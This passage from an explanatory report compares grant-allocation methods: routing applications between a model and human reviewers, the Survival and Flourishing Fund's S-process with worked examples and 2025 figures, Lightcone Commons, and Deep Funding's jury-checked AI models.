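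| Who decides | Correct decisions out of 100 |
|---|---|
| The model | 76 |
| Reviewers | 78 |
| Each application goes to the right one | 84 |
| A quarter of each kind goes to the wrong one | 80.5 |
| Half of each kind goes to the wrong one | 77 |

Perfect sorting produces six more correct decisions than the reviewers alone and cuts their reading by 60%. This gain depends on telling the two kinds apart beforehand, and sorting at random is worse than having the reviewers decide everything.

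The rule for choosing which applications people review should compare the model's accuracy with theirs. Solve's tool refers the applications it is least sure about to staff, which is sensible if staff are better at judging those. But some applications are hard for everyone. If the model and the reviewers are both right 55% of the time on them, the extra reading doesn't help. A specialist's time would be better used on applications where the model is right 85% of the time and the specialist 99%, even though the model seems confident about them.

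In the Colorado trial, the score made almost no difference for simple referrals but helped with complicated ones, where the team saw the score and also discussed the case. This suggests that an agency could decide simple cases by rule and save its meetings for the complicated ones, where the team would also see the score. Nobody has tested that arrangement against full discussion of every case.

A funder setting up any such division has to know how accurate people and the model are on each kind of application. It could have both independently decide the same random sample of each kind. An expert could settle disagreements about facts, such as eligibility, within days. To settle disagreements about forecasts, the funder would have to give grants to some of the applications that only the people or only the model chose, and wait for the results.

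## The Survival and Flourishing Fund: people state values and an algorithm divides the money

At the Survival and Flourishing Fund, people state how much each grant would be worth, and an algorithm uses those values to work out who gets what. The algorithm does not assess applicants itself. The fund supports work on humanity's long-term future, mostly with money from Jaan Tallinn, an investor who co-founded Skype. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) estimates that about $29 million of the $34.33 million the fund recommended in 2025 went to organisations working on AI.

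### How the S-process works

The fund calls its method the S-process, with the S standing for "simulation". According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *S-Process for making grant recommendations*, the funders of each round agree on four to twelve "recommenders", who read the applications. The round then runs roughly like this:

1. An applicant normally needs an early award, called a speculation grant, from one of a group of people whom Tallinn or the fund's advisers trust. Over 95% of the applications evaluated in past rounds had one.
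2. Each recommender states a marginal value function for each application they evaluate. This is a curve that gives the value of the next dollar, depending on how much the organisation already has from the round. It normally slopes downwards, because the first $50,000 might hire a researcher and the fifth might pay for a nicer office.
3. The algorithm simulates the grants. Recommenders take turns, and on each turn the algorithm spends a small sum of that recommender's money wherever that recommender's curve is highest.
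4. The recommenders discuss their evaluations and revise their curves. They choose topics by approval voting, in which each person can vote for as many topics as they like. The algorithm recalculates the grants until the last meeting ends.
5. The funder draws similar curves for the recommenders, stating how valuable it would be to let each of them direct more money. The funder can also adjust the final amounts.

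The funder doesn't have to follow the result. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) lists a recommendation of $223,000 for a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Tallinn had given the group $1 million on his own initiative before the round ended.

### Two recommenders and $60,000

Suppose two recommenders, Ruth and Omar, each direct $30,000, and organisations A, B and C each ask for $30,000. The table shows the value each recommender puts on an organisation's first, second and third $10,000, regardless of who pays it.

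| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 10, 8, 5 | 2, 0, 0 | 7, 4, 2 |
| Omar | 0, 0, 0 | 10, 9, 6 | 7, 4, 2 |

Ruth goes first and gives $10,000 to A. Omar gives $10,000 to B. On their second turns they do the same, since A's second $10,000 is worth 8 to Ruth and B's is worth 9 to Omar. Ruth then gives her next $10,000 to C, because C's first $10,000 is worth 7 to her and A's third is worth 5. Now that C has $10,000, its next $10,000 is worth only 4 to Omar, so he gives his last $10,000 to B.

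Other ways of combining the same opinions give quite different grants:

| Method | A | B | C | Total value to Ruth | Total value to Omar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taking turns | $20,000 | $30,000 | $10,000 | 27 | 32 |
| Averaging the curves | $20,000 | $20,000 | $20,000 | 31 | 30 |
| Averaging scores | $0 | $30,000 | $30,000 | 15 | 38 |
| Majority vote | $0 | $0 | $30,000 | 13 | 13 |

Under "averaging scores", each recommender scores an organisation by the value they place on its first $10,000, and the funder pays the two organisations with the highest averages in full. A comes last with an average of 5, although Ruth thinks its first $10,000 is the best use of the money available. Under the majority vote, each recommender approves any organisation whose first $10,000 they value at 5 or more. With two recommenders, a majority requires both, so only C wins and half of the budget is left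 over.

Averaging the curves produces the most total value, 61 against 59 for taking turns. It always will if one of Ruth's points is worth the same as one of Omar's, which nobody can check. If Omar doubled all his numbers, averaging would move $10,000 from A to B, while the result of taking turns would stay the same, because that method only compares Omar's numbers with each other.

Taking turns has its own flaw, which is that the order affects who pays for what. If Omar had gone first, he would have paid for C, and Ruth would have had another $10,000 for A. The real process moves much smaller sums on each turn, which reduces this effect.

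### The 2025 round

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) describes a round with 12 recommenders in three groups. Recommenders in the Freedom Track looked especially for work against concentrations of power, and those in the Fairness Track looked especially for ways that AI could help disadvantaged people, but all recommenders could fund any eligible application. The fund also added a simulated recommender, the Synthetic Mean Recommender, which used an average of everyone's curves, weighted to give each person equal influence.

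| Recommenders | Expected | Recommended | Per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main Track (6 people) | $6–12 million | $14.97 million | $2.5 million |
| Freedom Track (3) | $2–4 million | $13.99 million | $4.7 million |
| Fairness Track (3) | $2–4 million | $1.80 million | $0.6 million |
| Synthetic Mean Recommender | not given | $3.58 million | – |

On average, a Freedom Track recommender directed nearly eight times as much money as a Fairness Track recommender. Recommenders can only divide the money the funder allots to them, so most of this gap must come from Tallinn's curves for the recommenders and his final adjustments. His opinion of the 12 recommenders probably affected the grants more than any recommender's opinion of an applicant.

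One group's enthusiasm can account for most of a grant. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the dangers of advanced AI, got $1.61 million, 97% of it from the Freedom Track. The AI safety organisation FAR AI got $919,000, nearly three quarters of it from the simulated average. The average gave the institute nothing, but this doesn't prove that most recommenders disliked it, because even a supporter might see little value in another dollar after $1.6 million from other recommenders.

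The fund has tended to spend more than it planned. Its *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) gives $19.86 million for a round expected to cost $5–15 million, and its 2025 total was well above the expected $10–20 million. For 2026 the fund planned to distribute $20–40 million, with extra rounds for climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement.

### What the method does well

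The Survival and Flourishing Fund says it designed the process to favour projects that at least one recommender is excited about, even if the others aren't. This addresses the concern that panels turn down unusual ideas. At the "la Caixa" Foundation, two checkers agreed to discard an unusual project that later won a grant. In the S-process, one enthusiastic recommender with money to direct would have been enough to keep it from being rejected.

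The same feature means that a project can get money even if other recommenders consider it harmful. A would still get its $20,000 if Omar valued it at −100 instead of zero. Recommenders can try to talk each other out of such a grant, or publicly disown it by having the fund mark it with an asterisk. No grant had an asterisk in the second round of 2023. In 2025, Ovelle Bio, a company that got $667,000, had two. If the fund still uses the same notation, this means that two recommenders objected.

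Curves are also more useful than a ranking if the budget changes. To advise other donors, the Survival and Flourishing Fund reran the algorithm with more money in *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025). SecureBio, which works on preventing pandemics, would get $780,000 of the first extra $5 million but only $170,000 of the next $10 million. METR, which tests AI systems, would get $220,000 and then $990,000. A single ranking could not have shown that SecureBio's need was more limited than METR's.

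Tallinn's curves for the recommenders stopped at an extra $5 million, so the fund had to extrapolate them beyond that amount.

### Strategic statements

A recommender can gain by understating a value. Suppose Ruth, who goes first, pretends that C's first $10,000 is worth only 4 to her. Her last $10,000 then goes to A, and Omar pays for C because he values it more than B's third $10,000. Ruth gets everything she wanted from C without paying for it, and by her real values the outcome improves from 27 to 32. If Omar also understates C's value, C gets nothing and the outcome is worth only 25 to each of them, less than if both had been honest.

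A newer platform built on the S-process reduces the gain from hiding interest in a project. Oliver Habryka, who helped develop the process, launched the platform in 2026 with an announcement titled *Lightcone Commons*. People no longer take turns, and if several want to fund the same project, they share the cost in proportion to their budgets. Ruth and Omar would each pay $5,000 towards C, and A and B would get $25,000 each. If Ruth hid her interest in C, she would now gain only $5,000 for A instead of $10,000.

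The funder can also deter recommenders from gaming the process by cutting the budgets of those it catches or not inviting them back. But it has to notice the gaming, and an understated value looks the same as an honest low one.

Lightcone Commons also pays its evaluators 2% of the money they direct, so an evaluator who directs $1 million earns $20,000. This rewards evaluators for winning funders' trust, but it rewards good judgement only to the extent that funders can recognise it.

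Applicants have a simpler strategy, which is to ask for more. If a recommender's curve is a straight line from a for the first dollar down to zero at m dollars, the value of the next dollar after x dollars is a(1 − x/m). The algorithm keeps paying until this falls to λ, the value of the best alternative use of the money. The grant is therefore

x = m(1 − λ/a).

With a = 10, λ = 5 and m = $200,000, the organisation gets $100,000. If it convinces the recommender that it could find some use for up to $400,000, its grant doubles, even though its first dollar is worth no more than before. A recommender can correct for this by bending the curve, but only if they notice the problem.

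### False precision

Under the same formula, grants are sensitive to numbers that nobody can know accurately. If the recommender had put the value of the first dollar at 8 instead of 10, the grant would have fallen from $100,000 to $75,000. At 12, it would have been about $117,000. The fund publishes recommendations to the nearest thousand dollars, although few people could say whether their enthusiasm for a research group is an 8 or a 12.

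In the fund's defence, any funder has to choose an amount, and a panel that agrees on $100,000 has no better basis for that figure. The curves at least let the fund test how much a grant depends on guesses. It could change each recommender's numbers at random by 20%, rerun the algorithm a thousand times and publish the range of grants for each organisation. Recommenders could then spend their meetings on the organisations with the widest ranges.

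The algorithm can also contain value judgements. In 2025 it gave a boost to applicants who agreed to take some of their money as a matching pledge, which the fund pays only if other donors give too. The boost counts the other donors' money as extra, although some of them might have given it anyway. Habryka has dropped this rule from Lightcone Commons and lets evaluators decide what a matching pledge is worth.

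### What discussion does to the numbers

Recommenders state their initial values before the meetings and can change them until the end. As in the NIH panels, they may revise to correct a mistake or because they gave in to a confident colleague. They can also see the simulated grants as they revise, so a recommender who dislikes the result can adjust the curves until it looks right. A recommender who does this has chosen the grants directly and fitted the curves to that choice.

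The fund is unusually well placed to measure how discussion changes the allocation, because it has each recommender's initial and final curves. Running the algorithm on both sets would show how much money the discussion moved and to whom. It wouldn't show whether the changes were improvements, but if discussion moved only 2% of the money, several long meetings would be hard to justify.

Lightcone Commons doesn't require its evaluators to attend meetings, though Habryka expects that those who avoid discussion will attract less money. It gives evaluators AI tools to use as they choose. The Survival and Flourishing Fund also used AI in several ways in 2026, including to suggest improvements to recommenders' notes, according to a comment on Habryka's announcement. AI could therefore influence the values that evaluators state, even though the algorithm that divides the money doesn't evaluate applicants.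 An evaluator who copies a model's assessment into a curve is susceptible to the same automation bias as the screeners at MIT Solve.

### No outcomes to check against

Lightcone Commons says that the algorithms behind it have distributed over $100 million through the Survival and Flourishing Fund and a related programme, and it has now decided its own first round of grants. This shows that funders find the method practical. Whether it chooses better grants than a panel or a single programme officer is unknown. The usual tests would be hard to apply because the fund aims for the long-term survival and flourishing of sentient life, and nobody can count the catastrophes a grant prevented.

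The platform plans to give feedback to people who make quick grants on their own authority. If evaluators in the next round recommend money for the same project, the first part of that money refills the early grantmaker's budget. This sensibly rewards people for spotting projects that others later want to fund, but it only measures whether grantmakers agree, and they could all be wrong.

A funder could still test parts of the method. It could have two groups of recommenders evaluate the same applications separately, then compare the resulting grants, as researchers did with the NIH panels. It could also check short-term outcomes, such as whether an organisation hired the people it said it would.

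### Deep Funding: a jury checks a sample

A recommender can draw curves for perhaps a hundred organisations, but not for ten thousand. Deep Funding, which Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin described in his 2025 essay *AI as the engine, humans as the steering wheel*, is meant for problems of that size. The Ethereum blockchain relies on many pieces of free software, which in turn rely on others. Deep Funding tries to divide money among them according to how much each contributed.

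Anyone can enter an AI model that proposes each project's share of the money. A human jury then answers a random sample of questions, such as which of two projects contributed more and by how much. The models that best match the jury's answers determine how the money is divided. Stanford Impact Labs also relies on comparisons between pairs, but in this system people make the comparisons to judge the models.

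Suppose one model gives projects A, B and C shares of 50%, 30% and 20%, and another gives them 40%, 40% and 20%. The jury says A contributed twice as much as B, and B one and a half times as much as C. One way to score a model is to divide its ratio for each pair by the jury's ratio for the same pair, take the logarithm, square it, and add up the results.

| Comparison | Jury | First model | Error | Second model | Error |
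|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 2 | 1.67 | 0.03 | 1 | 0.48 |
| B to C | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 2 | 0.08 |
| Total | | | 0.03 | | 0.56 |

The first model wins, and its shares apply to every project, including the ones the jury never looked at.

The jury needs to answer enough questions for the better model to win reliably. If the winner is whichever model is closer to the jury's view on most of the sampled questions, a model that is closer on 60% of all possible questions wins only 68% of the time with five questions, but about 98% of the time with 101.

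A random sample also discourages cheating, because nobody knows in advance which shares the jury will check. But it protects the overall allocation better than any single project's share. If the jury checks 1% of the comparisons and a project appears in 20 of them, there is about an 82% chance that it checks none of those 20. Someone who enters a good model with an inflated share for their own project would therefore usually go undetected, unless the organisers look for such cases separately.

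In the S-process, people assign values to the projects, whereas in Deep Funding a model does most of the valuing and people decide which model to trust. Deep Funding saves people a lot of work, but the jury's opinion is the only standard, even if the jury overrates well-known projects.

### Forecasts and values in one number

In the study that settled the argument over Denver's police bullets, politicians judged values and ballistics experts judged facts. In the S-process, each person combines both judgments in a single number. When Ruth says that A's first $10,000 is worth 10, she might mean a 50% chance of a result worth 20 or a 10% chance of a result worth 100. When Omar says zero, he might think that A will fail, or he might not care whether it succeeds.

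More research on A could bring Ruth and Omar closer together if they disagree about its chances, but it won't help if they disagree about what matters. Asking them separately for the chance of success and the value of success would show which it is. It would also let the fund check forecasts against outcomes and eventually find out who forecasts better, since over many grants about half of the projects given a 50% chance should succeed.

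The values remain a matter of opinion. Stating them as curves lets colleagues question them and the algorithm apply them consistently, but a consistent recommender can still care about the wrong things. Tallinn can settle such disagreements by giving more money to the recommenders he agrees with, because it is his money. A public funder has no such right, so if UKRI tries weighted criteria, it will have to justify its choice of whose values set the weights.
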